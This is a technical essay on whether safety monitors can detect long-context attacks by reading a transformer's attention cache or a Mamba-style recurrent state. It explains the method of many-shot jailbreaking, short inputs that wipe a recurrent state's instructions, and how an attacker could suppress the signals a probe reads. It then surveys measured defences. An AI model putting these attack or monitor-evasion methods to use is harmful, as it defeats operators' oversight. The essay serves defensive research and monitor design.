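# Monitoring long-context attacks through a recurrent state or an attention cache

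## How attention caches and recurrent states remember a long prompt

A language model needs some memory of a long prompt to continue it. Transformers, the design behind most large language models, store a separate record for each piece of the prompt and read those records through an operation called attention. Recurrent models such as Mamba store a single array of fixed size and update it as each new piece arrives. The difference matters for safety because some attacks work through the memory of a very long prompt, and because a monitor, meaning any system that reads a model's text or internal numbers to flag misuse or attack, can in principle read that memory too. No single study appears to compare the two memories under such attacks from end to end, so the evidence comes from separate work on memory capacity, text reconstruction, detectors of harmful intent and the failures of safety classifiers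 on long inputs.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

In both kinds of model, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output and adds it to the vector, so every token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that accumulates the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

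Much of a layer's computation handles one position at a time. Information moves from earlier positions to later ones only in a dedicated step. In a transformer this step is attention, and in Mamba it is a recurrence helped by a short convolution over the last few tokens. The step lets the vector for a word like "it" carry information about what "it" refers to. The model's memory of a long prompt is whatever this step keeps from earlier tokens. Once the layers have finished with a position, the model no longer needs the residual stream vector there, and the vector is lost unless somebody saves it.

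### The attention cache

An attention layer computes three vectors from each token's residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To process token $t$, the layer compares that token's query $q_t$ with the key $k_i$ of every token up to and including $t$, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} w_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad w_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j)}.$$

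(Working models also divide each product by a constant.) A layer runs several of these operations, called "heads", in parallel. The model uses each query once and can then drop it, but it reuses the keys and values for every later token. It therefore stores one set of keys and values per token and attention layer in the attention cache, usually called the KV cache.

The attention cache grows in proportion to the prompt's length, and later text never changes existing entries. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) describe attention as both effective and inefficient because it "explicitly does not compress context at all". Above the first layer, keys and values come from residual vectors that already contain information from earlier positions, so each entry reflects the token's earlier context as well as the token itself.

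### The recurrent state and its selection gate

Mamba belongs to the state space models, a family of recurrent models that update their memory by a linear rule. At each token a Mamba layer computes

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$, $y_t$ is its output, and $h_t$ is the recurrent state, a fixed-size array holding all the information the layer keeps from earlier text. $A_t$ holds the decay factors, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the old state at each token. $B_t$ controls how the layer writes the new token into the state, and $C_t$ controls how it reads the state out. The layer applies this rule separately to each of its channels, and in the original Mamba each channel's state consists of 16 numbers.

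Earlier state space models used the same coefficients for every token. Gu and Dao made them depend on the token, chiefly through a positive step size $\Delta_t$, the selection gate. The layer computes $\Delta_t$ from the current token's vector and sets $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ is a negative number fixed in training. A large gate value therefore shrinks the old content and writes the new token strongly, and a value near zero leaves the state almost as it was. In the simplest case, with one number of state per channel, Gu and Dao prove that the rule reduces to

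$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\, h_{t-1} + g_t x_t,$$

with $g_t$ between 0 and 1. A token with $g_t = 0.01$ replaces one per cent of the state. A token with $g_t = 1$ replaces all of it. Gu and Dao count this as a strength, since a model can throw out irrelevant history, or clear its state at the boundary between two unrelated documents that happen to share a sequence. An attacker who wants a model to lose its instructions would be glad of the same mechanism.

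As the rule is applied repeatedly, a token's contribution to the state shrinks by the product of all the later decay factors. Each factor is an exponential, so the product equals $\exp(A \cdot S)$, where $S$ is the sum of the gate values since the token arrived. With $A = -1$, half the contribution is left after about 693 tokens if each has a gate of 0.001, or after about seven if each has a gate of 0.1. Gu and Dao draw the gate's starting values from the range 0.001 to 0.1, and training then changes them. A single token with a gate of 5 shrinks the contribution as much as 5,000 tokens at 0.001, leaving less than one per cent. The 16 numbers in a channel also start with different values of $A$, from −1 to −16, so some parts of the state fade sixteen times as fast as others.

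Old text can survive decay in a recurrent state if the gates stay nearly shut. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on a task in which the model sees one token follow another and must produce the second when the first appears again. The training sequences had 256 tokens, and the model still answered perfectly on sequences of about a million. This was a toy problem, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens and one association to retain, so the result is little evidence of how much of a real prompt survives.

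In full-sized language models, the gates are less reliable. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models of seven to eight billion parameters a name to look up and then a phone book, so that each model had to retain only one number. Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. When the researchers raised the gate values at the digits of the wanted number, accuracy became nearly perfect, and when they lowered them, it dropped close to zero. They found that the signal that an entry matters reaches the gates only after several layers, too late for some of the layers that should have stored the number. The contents of a state therefore depend on the gate values set while the model reads, as well as on the state's capacity.

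Two later designs change the update. In Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced, all the channels of a head share one decay factor, a simplification that makes much larger states affordable. Gated DeltaNet adds an erasing step, which removes some of what the state already holds under a new token's key before it writes the new value there. *ReplaySSM*, a technical write-up on faster text generation with these models, sets the two rules side by side, in the vocabulary of attention. Slightly rearranged, they are:

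$$\text{Mamba-2:}\quad S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, v_t k_t^\top$$

$$\text{Gated DeltaNet:}\quad S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - a_t S_{t-1} k_t)\, k_t^\top$$

$S_t$ is the state of one head, now a matrix, and the layer reads it by multiplying it with a query, $y_t = S_t q_t$. The factor $a_t$ is Mamba-2's decay factor, which *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), a study of how Mamba learns patterns from its context, likewise describes as a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. (Gated DeltaNet computes a decay factor of its own for the same place. The product $a_t S_{t-1} k_t$ is what the faded state still returns for the new token's key, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the layer erases that and writes $v_t$ instead.)

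With the rule in this form, the kinship with attention is plain. Multiplying out the Mamba-2 update gives

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} s_{j,t}\,(k_j \cdot q_t)\, v_j,$$

where $s_{j,t}$ combines token $j$'s own gate value with all the decay since. Attention also outputs a weighted sum of values, with weights that depend on how well keys match the query. But an attention layer still has every key and value on hand when the query arrives, whereas a recurrent layer added them together beforehand and kept only the total. Different prompts can produce nearly the same total.

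*ReplaySSM* treats the loss as a practical problem. Much serving software speeds up generation by drafting several tokens with little compute and then checking them, and it must undo the drafts that fail the check. With an attention cache, it does this by moving a pointer back. That doesn't work with a recurrent state, because the summary is "lossy and irreversible", so the software usually saves a full copy of the state for every drafted token. The description is fair if it refers to exact reversal, but it leaves open how much of the text a decoder trained for the purpose could reconstruct from the state.

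### How large the two memories are

Three public models allow a fairly clean comparison of size. Pythia-2.8B is a transformer. Gu and Dao trained Mamba-2.8B on the same collection of text, with the same tokenizer and for the same 300 billion tokens, and Dao and Gu later did the same with Mamba-2 2.7B. All three have a residual stream of 2,560 numbers, according to the configurations listed in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026). Pythia has 32 layers and the two Mamba models each have 64, because two Mamba blocks match one transformer layer, which contains an attention step and a feed-forward step.

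Pythia stores a key and a value, each as wide as the residual stream, in each of its 32 layers. Mamba doubles the width to 5,120 channels inside each block and stores 16 numbers per channel. Mamba-2 arranges the same 5,120 channels as 80 heads of 64 and stores 128 numbers per channel. At two bytes per number, the totals are as follows.

| Memory | Numbers stored | Size at 16 bits | Equivalent in Pythia's cache |
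|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, cache for one token | 2 × 32 × 2,560 = 163,840 | 320 KiB | 1 token |
| Mamba-2.8B, entire state | 64 × 5,120 × 16 = 5,242,880 | 10 MiB | 32 tokens |
| Mamba-2 2.7B, entire state | 64 × 80 × 64 × 128 = 41,943,040 | 80 MiB | 256 tokens |

Mamba-2.8B's state for an entire prompt takes up as much memory as Pythia's cache for about two sentences. Mamba-2's state takes up as much as Pythia's cache for a longish paragraph or two. Gu and Dao trained Mamba with a context length of 2,048 tokens, which Pythia's developers also used. At that length, Pythia's cache takes up 640 MiB, which is 64 times the size of Mamba's state and eight times the size of Mamba-2's. For any transformer with a cache like Pythia's, these ratios grow in proportion to the length of the prompt.

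These figures depend on engineering choices. *ReplaySSM* uses four bytes per number of state in its memory estimates, which would double both state sizes and make them equal to 64 and 512 tokens of a 16-bit cache. The table also leaves out the buffer of recent inputs that Mamba's short convolution needs, about 2.5 MiB in Mamba-2.8B. Sharing keys and values between attention heads would change the comparison more. Pythia gives every head its own keys and values, but many newer transformers let a group of heads share one set. If eight heads shared each set, Pythia's cache would shrink to 40 KiB per token, and the Mamba-2 state would take as much memory as 2,048 tokens of cache instead of 256.

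A recurrent state is much smaller than an attention cache but still large compared with a prompt of ordinary length. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, two bytes are enough to identify a token, so a 10 MiB state could in principle list more than five million of them. The cache is much larger than the text it represents because it stores each token, at every layer, in a form that attention can use immediately. Comparing the two in bytes therefore doesn't show how much text the state can hold. In practice, the limit is what the model has learned to write to the state and read back.

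State size still affects recall. Dao and Gu tested small models on a task in which a sequence contains many pairs of tokens and the model must then recall the partners of many of them. The original Mamba struggled. Mamba-2 did better each time the researchers enlarged its state, from 16 numbers per channel to 64 and then to 256. It also beat the original Mamba when both had 16, and Dao and Gu write that they are not sure which part of the new design explains the improvement. Given these results and the phone-book experiment, state size alone is a poor predictor of what a given model will retain.

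### Long-context attacks and what a monitor may read

A long-context attack is an input that gets its effect from the way a model handles a long prompt, where the same harmful content on its own would fail or get caught. Such attacks come in at least three kinds:

- **Many repeated examples.** Many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, so that the model continues the pattern, and its success rises with the number of examples roughly along a power law.
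- **One harmful part in benign text.** The attacker buries a single dangerous request or instruction in a mass of innocent material, where it makes up a tiny share of what the model and any safety check have to read.
- **A short input that makes the model forget.** Against a recurrent model, a brief string can cause the state to lose most of what it held, possibly including the developer's instructions at the start of the prompt.

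A monitor can read up to four things: the text, the residual stream, the attention cache and the recurrent state. Whoever runs the model always has the complete, exact text, but judging a long text takes computation and usually a second model. The residual stream shows the model's own processing one position at a time, so a monitor has to run alongside the model or save the vectors as they appear. A transformer's cache keeps something for every position, so a monitor can wait until the end of the prompt and then inspect what was stored for any part of it. A recurrent model's final state is a single array for the entire prompt. Wang and Reid treat the residual stream and the state as two points at which to observe the same model, the first local to a token and the second a compression of everything before it. Hybrid models, which mix recurrent and attention layers, have both a state and a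 cache.

The operator of a recurrent model could also save copies of the state along the way, and a monitor could then look through them for the point where something changed. Saving Mamba-2.8B's state every 32 tokens takes as much memory as Pythia's full cache, so copying that often loses the memory saving that made the recurrent design attractive. Saving a copy every thousand tokens or so takes little memory.

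Researchers commonly read a model's internal numbers by training a probe, a small classifier that takes them as input. The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score. Yarden and colleagues used such probes to find where in the network a Mamba model identifies the wanted phone-book entry. They trained a separate probe for each layer on the token's vector, and others on the gate values and on the state itself, flattened into one long list. The state is harder to probe because it is so large. A linear probe on the residual stream of Mamba-2 2.7B needs 2,560 weights, while one that reads the full state of a single layer needs 655,360 and is correspondingly more likely to fit accidents of its training examples.

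A probe or other detector produces a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that score above that threshold. When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a service receives a million harmless prompts and a hundred attacks, and its monitor catches 90 of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The monitor will raise 10,090 alarms, and fewer than 1% of them will be genuine.

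Research papers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC (Yarden and colleagues write AUC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC is a convenient summary, but it can badly mislead an operator because detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at low false-alarm rates. A detector that scores nine attacks in ten above every harmless input and the tenth below them all has an AUROC of 0.9 and can catch 90 per cent of attacks with no false alarms. Another detector that scores a tenth of harmless inputs above every attack and the rest below every attack has the same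 AUROC, but catches no attacks at a false-alarm rate of one per cent.

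## Three senses in which a monitor can recover information

When a probe on a model's memory reaches a high AUROC, the memory must carry some trace of what the probe detects. The score doesn't show how much of the prompt remains in memory, whether a better monitor could recover more of it, or whether the model uses it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, similarly divides what researchers mean by a "representation" into information, usable information and information in actual use. The same division applies to a model's memory of a prompt.

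### Stored, readable and used

Let $X$ be the prompt, $M$ the memory a model has built after reading it, and $Y$ some fact about the prompt that a monitor is meant to recover, such as whether it contains an attack.

A memory *stores* $Y$ completely if it determines $Y$, so that no two prompts that differ in $Y$ leave the same memory behind. Storage can also be partial, and mutual information measures how much there is:

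$$I(M;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid M).$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ in bits, and $H(Y \mid M)$ is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows $M$ and has unlimited computing power. A fact is *readable* if some monitor from a stated class, such as the linear probes, can predict it better with the memory than without it. The model *uses* the fact if changing only what the memory holds about it would change the model's output.

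Three imaginary memories pull these senses apart. Suppose that a memory consists of the entire conversation, encrypted with a public-key scheme such as RSA. With unlimited computation anyone could work back to the text, so the memory stores every word. A monitor with an ordinary computer and no key can read nothing. Baker and colleagues make the same point about an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for somebody who has the key and the means to apply it. Language models don't encrypt their memories on purpose, but training fits a model's later computations to whatever code its memory uses, and an outside probe has to learn that code from examples. (The cipher has to be one that brute force could break. If the key were random, as long as the message and thrown away, the memory would not even store the text.)

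If the memory is a single flag that switches on when the model reads something harmful and then stays on, it doesn't preserve the wording, where the harmful text occurred, or whether that text was a quotation in a news report. A monitor can still read from the flag whether the model registered harm, but nobody can tell from the flag alone whether the model misjudged the text.

The last imaginary memory is a running count of the times an assistant in the prompt has complied with a harmful request. Eight bits can hold a count from 0 to 255. The count preserves the pattern that many-shot jailbreaking depends on, but none of the wording. In the terms that Baker and colleagues take from machine learning, it is sufficient for the question "were there more than 50?" because it contains everything needed to answer. It isn't minimal, since a yes-or-no flag would be enough. It is useless for determining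 what the requests were about.

An engineer could also test whether the model uses the count by resetting it from 200 to 0 and letting the model continue. If the model now refuses, it was using the count. If it still complies, the count was readable but unused, and the attack works in some other way.

Real models contain information they don't use. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) describes transformers whose internal vectors revealed where in a long text the wanted fact lay, even when the models failed to use that in their answers. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) turned the idea of a reset into a general method, which removes a property from a model's vectors and checks whether its behaviour changes, and found that a high probe score doesn't imply use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured this gap in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers took a probe that separates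 true statements from false ones and broke it down into features, which are small components of the model's internal vectors. Deleting features that both the probe and the model used flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Deleting equally many that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

A monitor can raise an alarm based on information that the model ignores, but an attacker who learns that a probe reads this information may be able to suppress it without weakening the attack. Removing a signal that the attack needs would presumably spoil the attack too.

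### Why computation can help a monitor that it cannot inform

The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, limits what any monitor can do. No function of a memory can hold more information about a label than the memory does. If $g$ is any computation on the memory, with or without randomness, then

$$I(g(M);Y) \;\le\; I(M;Y) \;\le\; I(X;Y).$$

The right-hand inequality holds because the model computes the memory from the prompt. A monitor has general knowledge from its own training, but it has no source of facts about this prompt beyond the memory.

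In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the theorem to BERT, an early transformer that turns sentences into vectors. They proved that if no two sentences produce the same vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The same holds for harmful intent, so an ideal reader can learn nothing about a prompt from a cache or a state that it couldn't learn from the transcript. Whether the model will comply also depends only on the text, the model's weights and random sampling. A monitor that has the transcript therefore gains from reading the memory only if something is easier to read there. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that research on probes should pursue ease of extraction, but left others to define it.

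A definition had in fact just appeared. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the all-powerful observer with a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors. Each predictor $f$ takes the memory and assigns probabilities to the possible values of $Y$. The remaining uncertainty is the smallest average surprise that any member of the family can achieve,

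$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid M) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[M](Y)\big],$$

and usable information is the amount by which the memory reduces it:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(M \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid M).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the same quantity for predictors without access to the memory. Suppose half of all prompts are attacks, so the initial uncertainty is one bit. If the best linear probe always assigns 90% probability to its prediction and is right 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the memory holds 0.53 bits that linear probes can use. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

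Decryption can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of RSA-encrypted text and a family of predictors made for ordinary language. Before decryption, the usable information about any label is close to zero. Afterwards it is substantial, although the decrypted text is only a function of the encrypted text. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, which still holds for mutual information but not for usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that a transformation creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. A model's layers can do the same for a monitor by turning a long, indirect request into a vector from which a simple probe can detect the intent.

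*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) refines this idea by dividing what a limited observer finds in data into structure it can learn and content it can only treat as random. A file of random passwords contains a lot of random content and almost no structure. The distinction matters for memory because capacity measured in bits does not distinguish between the two.

Under these definitions, a probe that predicts the label well on fresh examples shows that the memory stores the fact and that this kind of probe can read it. If the probe fails, the information may be absent or the probe may be too weak, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

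A probe's success also needs checking, because the probe may have memorised its training labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the usual safeguards, one of which is to train the same probe on randomly shuffled labels and measure how well it does by memorising. This check is especially useful for a recurrent state, which has hundreds of thousands of numbers per layer. Researchers disagree about whether probes should be simple, to reveal how a model organises information, or as strong as possible, to miss less of it. The choice is easier for a working monitor, because the operator wants the probe that catches the most attacks on new data, of those practical to run.

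### The argument that a recurrent state hides more of an attack

The case against monitoring a recurrent state is short:

1. A monitor that reads only the memory sees only what the memory holds.
2. A fixed-size state holds less of a long prompt than a full attention cache.
3. So the monitor of a state sees less of an attack.

**What the memory holds.** Premise 1 restates the data processing inequality, so it needs no experiment. But it sets only an upper limit on what a monitor can recover, and a monitor can misread a complete record. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove a version of this for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The reasoning must contain information about the model's output for monitoring to succeed, but that isn't enough. They trace a real monitor's shortfall to two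 errors. The monitor may misjudge what the record implies about the model's coming output (the "information gap"), or it may know the output and still misjudge whether it counts as misconduct (the "elicitation error"). A model that monitors itself has no information gap, since it can read its own code, but it can still make the elicitation error.

Both errors could also affect a monitor that reads a cache. The errors of judgement can be large. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged between 29% and 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in an independent test set. Researchers can test how much completeness helps by giving monitors the full transcript and counting missed attacks and false alarms, especially when the harmful part is a tiny share of a long text.

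**How much a state holds.** Premise 2 seems to follow from simple arithmetic. A state of $S$ numbers at $b$ bits each can hold at most $bS$ bits about what the model has read. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives this limit without assuming anything about the update rule. Zhou (2026) proves in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* that if the state and the work per token both stay fixed as the prompt grows, the number of facts a model can recall cannot keep growing in proportion to the prompt's length.

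Those limits are high, however, since even Mamba-2.8B's state could in principle hold a list of about five million tokens. In Zhou's experiments with five small models, recall stayed below the theoretical limit.

In practice, then, the limit is how much of its state a model uses, not the state's raw size. Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, warn that capacity alone can mislead, and propose measuring the smallest state that could reproduce a layer's actual dependence on earlier inputs. By that measure, a model may leave much of its memory unused. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) reports an example in which models had to remember pairs of items scattered among distracting tokens. Mamba's update rule and two alternatives did no better than chance at any length tested, although earlier results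 had shown that the state could hold eight times as much. The training signal came from a single token at the end of each sequence, which was too little to teach the models what to store.

In the phone-book experiments of Yarden and colleagues, putting one marker word in front of the wanted entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long lists. The marker also made the wanted information easier to read from the state with probes. An openly dangerous request may serve as its own marker in a similar way, while a bland sentence that is harmful only because of something said 10,000 tokens earlier may not. This is a guess based on phone-book experiments, and it should be tested on attacks before anyone relies on it.

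Premise 2 may well be true of most long prompts, but if so, it is because of what models learn to store, and we can't establish that by arithmetic. The direct test is to train equally strong decoders to reconstruct the same texts from a cache and from a state, at increasing lengths. The test also needs a control decoder with access to neither the cache nor the state, because a good language model can guess a fair amount of any text.

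A monitor could still detect an attack even if its recurrent state loses most of the text, because a verdict of "harmful" requires very little information. The table gives the most information that various answers could require, assuming a prompt of 100,000 tokens.

| What the monitor wants to know | Bits needed at most |
|---|---|
| Whether the prompt contains an attack | 1 |
| How many compliant answers it contains, from 0 to 255 | 8 |
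| At which token the harmful part begins | 17 |
| The exact text | about 1.6 million |

If only one prompt in a thousand is an attack, the verdict carries about 0.011 bits on average. A state could lose nearly all information about the prompt and still support the verdict, as the imaginary flag does.

But the state has to keep the right bits, and the model selects them before the monitor's query is known. Yarden and colleagues gave their models the wanted name first. Had the name come last, the models would have needed to store the whole phone book. A monitor's query also comes last. Training to predict text somewhat encourages a model to track harm, since harmful requests often lead to refusals, but it does little to make the model retain whatever else an operator may later want to know. A monitor can answer far more of these later queries from an attention cache. The argument therefore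 supports only the narrower conclusion that a monitor reading a state can answer fewer questions about a prompt. Whether the prompt contains an attack may or may not be one of the questions it can no longer answer.

Only a comparison of detectors can show whether a monitor can detect attacks as well from a recurrent state as from an attention cache. Researchers would need to test a transformer and a recurrent model with similar training on the same attacks, and on harmless prompts that match the attacks in length and layout so that a probe can't succeed by recognising the format. They would then compare the share of attacks each monitor catches at the same low false-alarm rate. If the shares were equal, the recurrent state would be good enough for detection, even if no decoder could recover a sentence of the prompt from it.

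## Many-shot jailbreaking and what it needs from memory

Many-shot jailbreaking exploits in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changes to its weights. The attacker collects questions that a chat model would normally refuse, pairs each with a helpful answer, formats the pairs as an earlier conversation and puts the real question last. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, who named the attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), had a model without safety training write the examples. Such prompts became practical in 2023, when the longest context windows (the amount of text a model accepts at once) grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million.

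In tests on Claude 2.0, a leading chat model at the time, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. About 128 were enough to make all five models in the comparison give undesirable answers to yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. For requests for harmful help, the success rate did not plateau as the prompt grew to nearly 70,000 tokens. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), which studies multimodal prompts, reports that success rises with the number of harmful examples in every model tested, including newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5.

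### How success grows with the number of examples

Anil and colleagues mostly tracked the probability that a model assigns to a particular harmful answer, because this shows progress even while outright success is rare. With $n$ examples in the prompt, the results fit a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

The left-hand side is the model's average surprisal (negative log-probability) for the harmful answer. $C$ sets how high the surprisal starts, $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls as examples are added, and $K$ is its floor. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on log-log axes.

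With invented values of $C = 16$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, the surprise is 4 after 16 examples, 2 after 64 and 1 after 256. These correspond to probabilities of about 2%, 14% and 37%. Each time the attacker quadruples the number of examples, the surprise halves.

Ordinary safety training raised $C$ but did not reduce $\alpha$. Anil and colleagues also trained models on attacks of up to ten examples, with harmless replies as the target, and the slope on longer attacks hardly changed. In the invented case, doubling $C$ means the attacker needs four times as many examples, which is a serious obstacle in a short context window but a minor one in a window of a million tokens. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a larger $\alpha$, so fewer examples were enough to jailbreak them.

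The same kind of curve appeared on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that the attack works through general in-context learning. If so, it will be hard to remove the vulnerability without making the model worse at learning from legitimate examples.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) replicated the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with examples from three sources.

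### The effect of length alone

The length of an attack prompt can affect its success separately from its harmful content. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested open Llama and Qwen models by filling prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of material and then asking one of 50 clearly harmful questions. When they compared prompts containing 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples at matched total lengths, the success rate varied with length rather than with the number of examples.

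Harmless question-and-answer examples worked about as well as harmful ones, and better in the Llama models. Ordinary prose, meaningless placeholder text and a single harmless example repeated many times also worked. The success rate typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and recovered close to the maximum length.

Two features of the experiment limit its conclusions. First, most of the prompts opened with an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted the attack until the prompt approached its maximum length. Second, the models had been through safety training, which Llama 3.1's developers reported included defences against many-shot attacks in their case. When Kim and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning, harmful examples worked better than harmless ones, as the original account predicts. Training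 may have taught the tuned version to treat a run of harmful answers as a warning, but not to behave consistently when prompts are very long.

So a long prompt can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when it contains no examples of compliance for the model to copy. A filter that counts harmful examples would miss that kind of attack. But in the 2026 multimodal experiments, mixing in benign examples made the attack less successful, so the prompt's content still matters in some settings.

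### Two defences

An operator can remove the special markers in a user's message that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The attacker then has to invent substitute labels, which the model may not recognise as a conversation. Ackerman and Panickssery combined this with fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that end with the assistant refusing or answering politely. Half of these attacks used invented labels. The table gives the share of inappropriate answers, averaged across two judge models, for the longest attacks tested, which had 48 examples (28 for the third set).

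| Attack material | No defence | Markers stripped | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set used in training | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful questions, second set | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults, also used in training | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Contrary to the 2024 result, the fine-tuning flattened the slope as well as raising the starting point. Ackerman and Panickssery believe the invented labels in their training data explain the difference. They also suspect that stripping the markers worked so well partly because an eight-billion-parameter model is bad at interpreting unfamiliar labels, in which case stripping them would help less in a stronger model.

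On the first set of harmful questions, a slope remained. They extended the line and expected jailbreaks to begin again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They found this reassuring because it was four times the context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 models at 128,000 tokens, so a real attacker could easily reach that length. Fine-tuning did little harm to ordinary use. The fine-tuned model learned a harmless pattern from examples as well as before and refused fewer innocent requests, although the judges preferred the original model's style in everyday conversation.

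The other defence leaves the model alone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, append one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal after the user's question. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this reduced the attack's success on a standard set of harmful requests from 63.5% to 4.2%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it fell from 39.5% to 3.5%, and on GPT-4o, which was more resistant to begin with, from 10.2% to 4.5%. Wrongful refusals by the Llama model rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test of innocent requests. (The main results give 63.5% as the rate with 32 attack examples, but a later test of longer prompts gives it as the peak, at 64, so the exact length behind the figure is uncertain.)

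The refusal's effect depends strongly on its position. The attack's success rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt and 42.5% with it in the middle. This fits an earlier test by Anil and colleagues, in which refusals placed before a 205-example attack reduced its success only from 61% to 54%, while warnings placed both before and after it reduced success to 2%.

Chen and colleagues explain the attack as a temporary version of harmful fine-tuning. They projected the model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt onto two dimensions that separate harmful from harmless requests. As they raised the number of examples from 1 to 16, the vector for the same harmful question moved steadily from the harmful side to the harmless side. A monitor that relies on this vector could therefore give the question a lower risk score as the attack gets stronger.

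The appended refusal cannot work by pulling the question's representation back to where it was, as they describe, because in a model that reads from left to right, later text cannot change what the model has already computed for earlier tokens. The refusal must instead act on the positions after it, where the answer begins. The mathematics behind the fine-tuning analogy is a first-order approximation that assumes small changes, although the paper sometimes presents it as proof of equivalence. These problems with the explanation do not affect the measured success rates.

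### Learning a pattern and looking up an example

Recurrent models are unreliable at recalling exact details. Whether this weakens many-shot jailbreaking depends on what the attack requires the model to remember.

Suppose a prompt contains 200 invented words with their translations and ends with a request for the translation of the 37th word. The model needs that exact pair, and a general impression of the list won't help. Now suppose the prompt contains 200 English sentences, each followed by the same sentence in capitals. The model needs only the rule, which it can store in a few bits without keeping any of the sentences.

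Many-shot jailbreaking looks much more like the second case. The attacker's question is normally absent from the examples, so there is no stored answer to retrieve. Anil and colleagues also tried removing the question's whole topic. When the final question was about deception, examples from all the other harmful categories worked as well as examples that included deception, but examples drawn only from discrimination failed. Variety apparently helps the model infer a broad rule of compliance. Kim and colleagues did not find that variety helped, and they suggest that the models may have been too familiar with their examples, which came from public datasets.

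Research on ordinary in-context learning also supports the idea of a compact summary. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) averaged the outputs of particular parts of a model over many prompts that demonstrate the same task. Adding the resulting average, called a function vector, to the model's computation can make it perform the task with no examples in the prompt. For tasks such as naming a country's capital, this worked in transformers and the original Mamba. It had little effect in Mamba-2, which may represent the task differently.

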